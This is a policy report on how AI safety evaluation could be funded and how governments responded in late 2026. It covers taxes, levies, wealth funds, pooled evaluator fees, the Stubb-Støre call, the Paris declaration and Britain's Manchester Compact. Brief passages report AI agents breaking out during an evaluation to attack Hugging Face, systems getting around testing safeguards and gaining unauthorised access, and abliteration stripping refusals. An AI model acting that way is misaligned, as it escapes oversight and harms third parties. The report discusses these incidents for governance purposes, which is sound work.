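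For the UN Panel and for countries without evaluators, lack of money is a much more immediate problem. A government that cannot pay one engineer to test models in its main languages gains little from a promise of access to them. But a two-year grant may only train people whom richer employers then hire away, so the funding has to last long enough for them to build a career at home.

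## How could money for safety work be raised, and who would control it?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that American local, state or federal governments could adopt, including taxes on the water that data centres use and on the wealth of people who own AI companies. But few of the best-known proposals for taxing AI would fund safety work, and most would fund jobs, income support or public ownership.

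One reason is that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. If AI replaces workers, the government will collect less just as more people need help. Lawmakers can more easily point to the people a jobs programme would help than to those who would benefit from safety tests.

| Proposal | Who pays, and how much | What the money is for | Who decides how to spend it |
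|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's wealth fund | AI companies, half their stock, once | Payments to Americans and other measures | Seven federal commissioners |
| Greg Casar's token tax | Major AI companies, 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Jobs in building and care | The federal government |
| Dario Amodei's tax | "Relevant companies" or investors, no rate given | Universal basic income | Governments |
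| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, 5% of its shares, perhaps more later | Donations or direct payments | Anthropic |
| Global Fund on AI | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | AI capacity in poorer countries | Donors, UN bodies and others |

### Membership fees for countries

An international AI agency could charge its members assessed contributions using the UN's formula, which starts from each country's share of world income, gives discounts for low income per person and heavy debt, and limits each share to between 0.001% and 22%. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, China 20% and Britain 4%. If an AI agency cost about $500 million a year, as the IAEA does, the United States would pay $110 million on the UN scale, China $100 million, Britain $20 million and the poorest members $5,000 each.

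Governments would pay these sums out of general taxation, so no new tax is necessary. But a government can easily avoid them by paying late, paying less or leaving, as the United States did in January 2026 when it left the World Health Organization with dues unpaid. A UN member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member of the Security Council would still have its veto. If the United States stayed out of the AI agency, the other members would have to pay 28% more to keep the same budget, or 72% more if China stayed out as well.

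Members must also decide who controls the budget. In the General Assembly each country has one vote, so the United States and China would pay 42% of the agency's costs but have only two of 193 votes. The International Monetary Fund instead gives more votes to members that contribute more money. Using that system would make the agency more attractive to both countries, but it would also give the two governments that most need inspecting the most control over the number of inspectors. Setting the inspection budget for five years at a time would reduce this problem, because a government could not cut it in response to a particular report.

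### Raising $3 billion from four companies

Governments could raise the money through a levy on the industry's capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Raising $3 billion, the target for António Guterres's Global Fund on AI, from the four companies in one year would therefore require a rate of about 0.41%. A company that spent $200 billion would owe about $830 million. If later increases brought the total to $775 billion, the rate would fall to 0.39%.

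No international body can collect such a levy, so national tax authorities would have to collect it and pass the money on. The result therefore depends on where the spending counts as taking place. If each country taxes the companies headquartered there, the levy raises money only if the US government agrees to collect it, because all four are American.

If each country instead taxes the data centres on its own territory, one country's refusal doesn't stop the others. If the four companies' spending is distributed across countries in the same way as known computing power, 75% of it is in the United States.

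| Who refuses to collect | Spending still covered | Raised at 0.41% | Rate needed for $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $725bn | $3bn | 0.41% |
| A country with 5% of the spending | $689bn | $2.85bn | 0.44% |
| The United States | $181bn | $0.75bn | 1.66% |

A small country's refusal hardly matters at first. The country could attract data centres later, but at this rate few companies would move. The chips for the training run in the earlier example cost about $5 billion and draw 160 megawatts. The levy on them would be $21 million, while a site where electricity costs one cent less per kilowatt-hour would save their owner $14 million a year. At 1.66% the levy would be $83 million, about six years of that saving, and American companies would have a good reason to build at home.

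Companies could also avoid the levy by leasing data centres from an owner it didn't cover, because rent is a running cost, not capital spending. A levy on four named companies would therefore soon raise less than planned, and a levy on everyone who builds a data centre above a certain size would be harder to avoid.

### Chips, data centres, profits, revenue or tokens

Very few companies make advanced chips, so a chip levy would need few collectors. A 1% levy on a $31,000 chip would raise $310. The collectors would need to know who had bought each chip, and inspectors need the same information for a register, so the levy could fund the register and its purchase records could supply the data. Ramzanali's list includes tariffs on imported chips and fees on exported ones, but the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so courts might strike down an export fee. Taiwan makes most of the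 chips and could collect a charge, but its government would be reluctant to tax its most important industry.

Data centres are easy to find and cannot move once built. But local governments compete to attract them, and many American states offer them tax exemptions. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ending 4% of these would bring in $3 billion without a new tax. Some of the breaks only postpone a company's tax bill, though, so part of the gain would be temporary.

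Senator Mark Kelly wants taxes on digital advertising revenue, the use of data and AI companies' excess profits, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian report. At current profit levels, the profits tax would raise little from the companies that build frontier models and more from those that sell them chips and computing power. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Anthropic did declare a profit for the second quarter of 2026, though Prospect, a British magazine, says many industry watchers were extremely sceptical.

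A revenue tax raises money whether or not a company makes a profit. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of AI revenue. Countries without frontier developers can use it too, by taxing what foreign companies sell to their residents. France already taxes large technology companies at 3% of their revenue. Jessi Jokelainen, a Finnish member of parliament, wants an EU-wide AI tax to fund the welfare state and would accept national taxes until then, according to Kansan Uutiset's *Tekoäly-yhtiöitä on voitava verottaa hyvinvointivaltion kantokyvyn turvaamiseksi, esittää Jessi Jokelainen*.

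The US government objects to such taxes. In June 2025 Canada dropped its own digital tax, also 3%, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that taxed American companies to pay for AI inspectors might therefore lose more in trade than it raised. The EU would be better able to resist US pressure if all its members adopted the tax.

The bill that Representatives Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced in August would tax the value of AI tokens, which are the units of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of a word. A flat charge per token would be easy to dodge, because a developer could redesign its system so that each token held more text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that a company would pay either 2% of the tokens' value or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated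 companies, whichever is more. The token tax is larger when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so a company with $10 billion in revenue and $20 billion worth of tokens would pay $400 million instead of $300 million.

This would matter for a company that gives much of its service away, provided the company and the tax authority can agree on what a free token is worth. It would not affect models whose weights anyone can download, because customers who run them on their own computers buy no tokens. A high token tax would therefore push some customers towards these models, which are harder to monitor. The push would be slight at 2% but might not be at 10%, the rate that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay.

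### Taxes for people who lose work

Casar's bill would spend its revenue on housing, infrastructure, and care for children and elderly people. Its tax rates start at 2% and 3% when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. In the Senate, Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and less generous tax treatment for data centres, and Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on their energy use. Osmonbekov reports that both plans would use at least some of the money to help workers. Bill Gates wants a tax on tokens and robots because he thinks the current tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines. The investment firm Bridgewater has suggested a token tax worth $600 billion, which isn't meant for safety work either. Half a percent of it would equal the Global Fund's target.

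In an essay published in June, Amodei named tax as one of five policy areas that governments need to rethink. He suggested that governments could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). This would happen only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Anthropic's economic plan is also conditional, whereas Casar's tax would start immediately. The Decoder reports that the plan reserves new taxes and AI wealth funds for a third stage, in which unemployment exceeds historic highs. If that means the highest rate since the Second World War, unemployment would have to pass the almost 15% it reached in April 2020.

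Neither timetable suits safety work. A tax that rises with unemployment brings in the most money after AI has changed the economy, but research on controlling AI is most useful before then. AI could also become dangerous without putting many people out of work. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a developer's own tests and had nothing to do with jobs.

Legislators could solve this by reserving a fixed share of the revenue for safety. If a 3% tax raised $3 billion, 5% of it would be $150 million a year, not far below what the IAEA spends on checking nuclear material. Total safety funding might not rise, though, because a finance ministry may cut the same amount from the testing institute's ordinary budget. A law could guard against this by requiring the government to keep paying at least what it paid before.

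The public would probably accept a new tax. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in American battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and another in which 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI. Campaign groups published both polls, and the second linked the tax to support for workers, so they are weak evidence that voters would support a tax to pay for evaluators.

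### Shares in AI companies

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take shares instead of cash. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), companies with $200 million in annual AI sales would hand over 50% of their stock. Companies that also had other businesses would first have to separate them from the AI business, so that the public owned only the AI part. The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners from candidates that Congress provided, and the Senate would confirm them.

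Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and would pay out 5% of it each year, or $350 billion. That is about $1,000 for every American. Spending $3 billion on safety work would take less than 1% of the annual payout. But Prospect points out that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the payout would replace only about 3% of their wages.

A company would owe nothing with $199 million in AI sales but would lose half of itself at $200 million, so many would stop growing, split up or move abroad to avoid the threshold. The established companies are too big to do that, but they could argue for years about which of their data centres belong to the AI business. A cash tax on yearly revenue is easier to calculate and doesn't jump suddenly at a threshold. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue that a tax is also the best way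 to secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI.

Some people in business and on the right also like the idea of sharing AI's gains. Trump said that "the public will become very rich" if the companies give something back (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman proposed giving 5% of OpenAI to an American wealth fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. According to Prospect, he might see this as a cheap way to buy protection from regulation, because a government with a large stake in AI companies would want them to succeed.

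A government that owned shares in the AI companies could be strongly tempted to weaken safety rules. Sanders values half the companies' stock at $7 trillion, which implies that they are worth $14 trillion. If a safety rule lowered their value by 1%, the public fund would lose $70 billion, compared with $7 billion if it held a 5% stake. The government would see the loss on the stock market the next day, but nobody could observe the accident that the rule had prevented. A government that held half the shares could also use its votes to insist on safety, so ownership doesn't have to weaken oversight. But the officials who voted the shares would be under pressure from everyone who received a dividend.

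Prospect compares such a fund with Norway's, which holds well over $2 trillion from oil and gas. Norway still issues licences for drilling in the Arctic, so a fund that benefits everyone can make a country less willing to restrict the industry the money comes from. But Norway invests the money in thousands of companies around the world. An American fund could also sell its AI shares and buy others, which would weaken its financial interest in AI companies' success. Alaska uses its oil money to pay each resident about $1,000 a year.

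In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by the member of parliament Liam Byrne, calls for a similar arrangement, a National AI Dividend Fund. Elon Musk has said he will give every American child one share in SpaceX next year, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. None of these plans is meant to fund safety work.

### Promises to share a windfall

A company can also promise a share of its future wealth without any law requiring it. In 2020, researchers at Oxford suggested that AI developers sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of their profits if those ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's yearly economic output, which is now over $1 trillion. A company might agree because the promise costs little while such profits seem remote. For the same reason, it provides no money for testing today's models.

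Anthropic's promise takes effect sooner. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Its board may add 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion.

Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the company has not disclosed the baseline, how it will count the increases, or whether there is a limit. The fund's size depends on the counting method. If the company's value triples and each step is half of the original baseline, there are four steps and the fund could hold 13%. If each step is half of the value at the previous step, there are only two and the fund could hold 9%. The board could also decide to add nothing.

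The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than a separate charity, so Anthropic will control it unless it sets up some other arrangement. Anthropic says this structure allows more kinds of giving, and it rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It gives helping workers as an example of how the money could be used. Anthropic will keep safety research in-house, saying that this work also has commercial value. The fund could still donate to outside safety groups, but they would then depend on a developer whose models they might want to criticise.

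Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. That figure combines the fund with the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and a scheme in which the company matches shares that employees donate. This is a large commitment, but the donors choose the causes, and no public body will have a say in how much goes to inspectors, schools or medicine.

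An endowment would be a better way to turn such wealth into independent funding. If a company gave $5 billion to a separate foundation run by evaluators and governments, and the foundation spent 4% a year, it would have $200 million every year without asking the company again. The foundation would need to sell the company's shares quickly, because otherwise a test result that reflected badly on the company could reduce the foundation's income.

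### The Global Fund on AI

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, none of which is safety work in the narrow sense.

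The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity. Over two to four years, it would help some of them get a national strategy, trained people, basic computing power and the ability to adapt existing models. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The plan has some value for safety because it would train officials to write and apply rules.

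Governments and foundations would provide most of the fund's money. A steering committee would guide the fund, and its members would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the countries that benefit. Independent panels would assess proposals. The plan also calls for advice from civil society and smaller donors, and for safeguards against too much commercial influence. The fund would close once it had met its goals, so it would not give a regulator permanent income.

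Technology platforms could voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, an amount the UN calls "virtually imperceptible" to customers. Raising $3 billion a year would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower one, which is about a quarter of the world's yearly output. Any platform could stop paying at any time.

The UN's comparison with Unitaid, a global health organisation, supports making the charge compulsory. Unitaid has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, from a charge on airline tickets. France and several other governments made airlines collect it, so passengers could not opt out and no airline lost business to a rival that refused. A similar charge on AI services could pay for inspectors, but not for a laboratory that builds frontier models.

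The UN report also describes a way to spend future contributions early. Governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds to investors against those pledges, and the governments' payments repay the investors. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. The UN report discusses using the method for AI infrastructure and training, but it would suit safety research at least as well. If ten governments each pledged $50 million a year for ten years, investors who wanted 4% interest would pay about $4.1 billion now for $5 billion of payments. Researchers could then spend most of the money before the next few generations of models arrive. Future governments would have to keep paying even if they no longer cared about the research.

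Little money is available so far. Guterres has said that he will soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a related network that will share expertise, but this costs much less than contributing to a fund. The UN report mentions a $60 billion African AI fund that governments agreed to set up in 2025, but warns that several such announcements didn't clearly identify where the money would come from.

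### Starting with foundations' money

In a 2024 plan for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Harris and Deb propose that philanthropists set up an Interim International AI Institution and begin the work at once, without waiting for governments. It would bring together technical, legal, policy and social science experts, develop good practices, and help governments that are writing AI rules at the same time avoid contradicting each other. It would publish what it tried and what it learned, so a later intergovernmental body could copy the parts that worked.

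Harris and Deb argue that foundations can take risks that governments cannot. Governments might take years or decades to negotiate a stable intergovernmental body, while a foundation's board can approve a grant in a few months. If an institution funded by foundations failed, taxpayers would lose nothing. Foundations have also helped international bodies through difficult periods. In 1997, when the United States was behind on its UN dues, the media owner Ted Turner promised $1 billion to support the UN's work.

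An interim institution funded by donors would have no power to demand information or money, and developers and governments could ignore it. It could draft standards well but would struggle to enforce them. Donations, unlike a levy, are also hard to make permanent, because donors often prefer to start projects and expect others to keep them running. If the interim institution did well, governments might use its success as an excuse not to pay for a permanent one.

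Foundations would also influence which problems the institution worked on. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by the creator of eBay, so the plan comes partly from a funder. Much of the money that donors could give to AI governance today comes from technology fortunes, some of it from AI companies. The institution could limit any one donor's influence by pooling gifts, publishing them and refusing those with conditions, but pooling would not help much if all the donors had made their money from the same few companies.

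### Evaluators whom developers pay

Developers could also pay for their own tests, as companies pay for their financial audits. The developer creates the risk and benefits from the release, so it seems fair that it should pay. This funding would not need a vote in any parliament, and it would grow with the number of models. In its framework for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the law require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators.

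Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would let the federal government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge the risk, but the laboratories might pay their salaries. Truthout, a left-wing site that opposes the bill, calls this a conflict of interest in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

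The charge is fair even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluation firm has three clients that each pay it $5 million a year, and one of them expects a harsh report. If that client leaves, the firm loses a third of its income. Without falsifying anything, the firm can protect itself by choosing easier tests, stopping testing sooner or describing a failure in milder words. Developers can also pick the firm with the most lenient reputation, which gives even strict firms a reason to soften.

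An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect their reports. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, a team of economists that included Esther Duflo changed this system for about half of several hundred factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, many reports put factories just below the legal limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

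In a similar scheme for AI, every developer above a certain size would pay into a pool in proportion to the compute it uses for training. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one at random for each model and pay it a fixed fee. A second team would repeat some of the tests. Evaluators would then lose no income by writing a harsh report, and developers couldn't choose their evaluators. With a pool of $200 million a year, as much as Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture, the scheme could pay for 40 evaluations at $5 million each.

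AI testing differs from pollution measurement in ways that would weaken the result. Gujarat had many auditors, a legal limit and instruments that two technicians would read the same way. If only three groups in the world can test a model's most dangerous abilities, developers will know them all, and choosing one at random will do little to conceal who will run the test. An evaluator may also hope for other work from a developer, such as consulting contracts or jobs for its staff, so the public body would have to ban such work for some years after a test. Two honest teams can also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so repeating a test can't easily expose a dishonest report until there is an agreed pass mark.

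Pooled funding doesn't help an evaluator if the developer refuses access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators still worried about future invitations. The law would have to give evaluators drawn by the public body the right to enter, see unreleased models and publish without the developer's permission.

Governments can avoid fees by doing the tests themselves. The American testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, according to its parent agency, NIST, and developers frequently give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. No developer pays the testers, but they depend on the developers' consent and on a government that may want its companies to win. Anthropic supports using independent evaluators alongside government testing. An advantage of this approach is that a model has to satisfy two organisations funded by different sources.

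Even a pool run by the state gives the payers some influence. American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff review their products. A company cannot choose its reviewer or get its money back after a rejection. But the fees provide almost half of the agency's budget, and every five years it negotiates the terms with the industry, including how quickly it should finish reviews. AI developers would bargain for speed too, and a few weeks' delay would matter more to them because they replace their models within months.

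A rule that no payer may provide more than a tenth of the pool would reduce the damage if any one of them left. But if only five developers are large enough to pay, they could provide at most half of the pool under this rule, and governments or foundations would have to provide the rest.

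## How have governments responded?

Fees, levies and pooled funds for evaluators would need governments to pass laws or sign treaties. Between September and early December 2026, governments mostly signed declarations, raised money for their own institutes and agreed to hold talks. About 30 countries asked the UN's members to explore creating an international institution for advanced AI. The United States and China were not among them, but they agreed to start talks with each other.

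### The Stubb and Støre call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN's headquarters in New York. Støre said that warnings from people in the AI companies had prompted it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text, which is under 300 words long. The signatories write that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They name no company, but they are clearly referring to the summer's incidents.

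They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

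Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, but the wording he signed is less ambitious. A body that only "enables" verification might supply agreed methods, or a place for governments to compare findings, and leave inspections to others. The third function, convening states when a threshold is reached, would need only an emergency forum.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries are European, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. Nine more joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, published at the end of October. The total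 is 29 or 30 countries, depending on whether the newspaper's original 21 includes the Commission, and the list is still open.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed at the launch. Five of the ten members of the network of testing institutes did (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), but Britain and the United States, which are also members, did not. So the first signatories were mostly countries that would receive models and test results from others, which helps to explain why they asked for access to evaluation as well as for rules.

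### What the call leaves undefined

The call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency or worldwide testing regime and doesn't specify the thresholds at which states would meet. It also has no deadline, budget or voting rule.

The signatories want testing to be mandatory, but they ask companies to require it in their own protocols, which companies can change. Only a law would make testing mandatory in the ordinary sense. The leaders do not promise to pass one, although most of them lead governments that could propose it.

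A request for pre-deployment testing doesn't cover everything a developer does with a model before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before there was anything to deploy. A developer could meet this request in full by testing every product before release and still run dangerous experiments on badly isolated computers. It could also spend months using an untested model internally to help build the next one, which is the practice that worries Amodei most.

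No one yet knows who counts as a qualified evaluator or how much access is enough. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, on terms OpenAI set. OpenAI and the investigators could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

Because the call was vague, Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya could sign within days, without consulting their parliaments. Vague requests also sometimes lead to action. The UN's members agreed in September 2024 that they wanted a scientific panel on AI, and they created one eleven months later. But that panel cost little and had no power over anyone. An institution that verifies anything will need agreement on the points that the call leaves out.

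Støre and Stubb hosted a follow-up meeting by video in late October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, reported on 28 October that the leaders had discussed practical steps, and he suggested starting with incident reporting. Interested countries would run a pilot programme to test secure ways of sharing information. He wants the programme to cover both near misses and actual harm, and to include governments and businesses that use frontier models as well as those that build them.

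His model is aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot fine them or take away their licences. People report more when the recipient cannot punish them. A similar scheme for AI might have helped in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had been harmed, so a scheme that collected only serious incidents would probably have missed the signs. A scheme for near misses would have caught them if the team had reported promptly and someone outside had understood what they meant.

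### The United Nations

Guterres backed the call on the day of its launch. He urged member states to explore an institution with the same three functions, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. He also linked the call to the UN Panel's brief on loss of control, which came out at the same time, and encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the Panel, which depends on people willing to supply information.

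The UN secretary-general's support has little formal effect, because he can propose an institution but only member states can create one, by a vote of the General Assembly or by treaty. In Bridgetown in November, he gave them a year to develop a multilateral framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet that deadline.

On 23 September the Security Council held a meeting on AI, at which Altman, Amodei and Bengio spoke. AP reported that the heads of the AI companies warned of the technology's dangers. When the Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, the debate was about risks that might appear later. By the September meeting, Altman's and Amodei's companies had disclosed break-ins by their own systems.

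At a briefing, Security Council members listen to invited speakers and make statements, but the result binds nobody. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Only three of the 15, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, were on the call's launch list. A General Assembly resolution is a more likely route for the signatories because it avoids the veto, though the Assembly cannot compel developers or governments to comply.

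### The European Union and its AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the call. A few weeks later, on 9 October, her colleague Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes her comments and a letter sent four days later, in which about 400 scientists asked for an international body. They think that models with hacking skills should at first run on computers with no connection to outside networks, and that voluntary commitments by the industry are not enough.

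Virkkunen has a better case than most officials who defend their existing rules, because the AI Act is binding and applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion.

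The Act has weaker rules for what happens inside a company. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will, so officials can learn of a model before its launch. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far the Act would have covered the tests that led to the July attack. The Act also does not apply to a laboratory that never sells in Europe, or to a government's own models.

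Her statement and von der Leyen's signature are compatible, because one can think Europe's law is adequate for Europe and still want other countries to adopt something similar. It is harder to say whether the Commission would accept the common standards that the call's signatories want if they differed from the Act, since the EU has already written its own.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, convened about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included leaders of eight other countries, the US treasury secretary, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and Yoshua Bengio, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration that governments and companies signed together. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026),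 and the Dutch government published it, with the list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Nine countries signed the declaration: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. So did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The French presidency called it the first declaration to unite company commitments behind an international response. That overstates how new it is, since companies made joint commitments in Seoul in 2024, which the declaration cites.

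The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would be useful because two institutes that test the same model today may use different tasks and report results that can't be compared. Much will depend on who decides which results are sensitive, because developers and security services both have reasons to classify results that way.

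The companies went further than the September call on one point, promising mechanisms that can shut down a model "including during training and internal use", the stage at which the July attack happened. The promise covers only operations within their control, so it does not apply to a model whose weights someone has stolen or downloaded. They "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but commit to no action against it.

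Other promises are conditional. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements. METR's visit to OpenAI, with its agreed questions and redactions, would satisfy that commitment. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing of them in countries without such standards.

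Governments made one clear commitment of their own, to offer confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation. Any of the nine could do this by passing a law, and it would strengthen one of the layers of verification that need no new technology. They also accept that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. At present, a hospital harmed by a foreign developer's AI agent would have to work out which country's courts to use and what standard of care the developer owed it.

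The declaration commits its signatories only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The September call went further by asking what an institution should do. Five of the nine governments had signed both, so the weaker wording probably reflects the views of the other four. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Libnanews also notes that the French communiqué has no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth.

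### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, didn't sign the September call when Stubb and Støre launched it. The next day he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" in a divided world and would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. He also announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). Britain's wish to mediate between Washington and other countries gives it a reason not to sign a call that Washington dislikes. Neither Burnham's speech nor his later proposals include a new international institution.

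In November Britain moved closer to the signatories. Burnham joined the Paris meeting, and three days later his AI minister, Narayan, signed a statement with Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers sharing methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks, as well as computing infrastructure and military AI. The ministers also want to find ways for the two countries' initiatives to support each other in international forums. The statement is not legally binding, and the cooperation depends on "available resources".

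Burnham presented his own plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, on 30 November. He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It is "highly uncertain" but believes that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

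He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four safeguards, which the government calls guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
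3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

A legislature could make the second and third safeguards legal duties now. Britain has not done so, and its testing is still voluntary. Other G20 governments may therefore ask why they should agree to impose requirements on developers that Britain has not.

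The institute's letter suggests that the first safeguard is a distant goal. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Read strictly, the first safeguard would therefore forbid anyone to build such a system until that evidence exists, which is close to what campaigners for a prohibition want. Burnham has not drawn this conclusion, and his government's statement does not make clear what should happen to a developer that cannot meet the standard.

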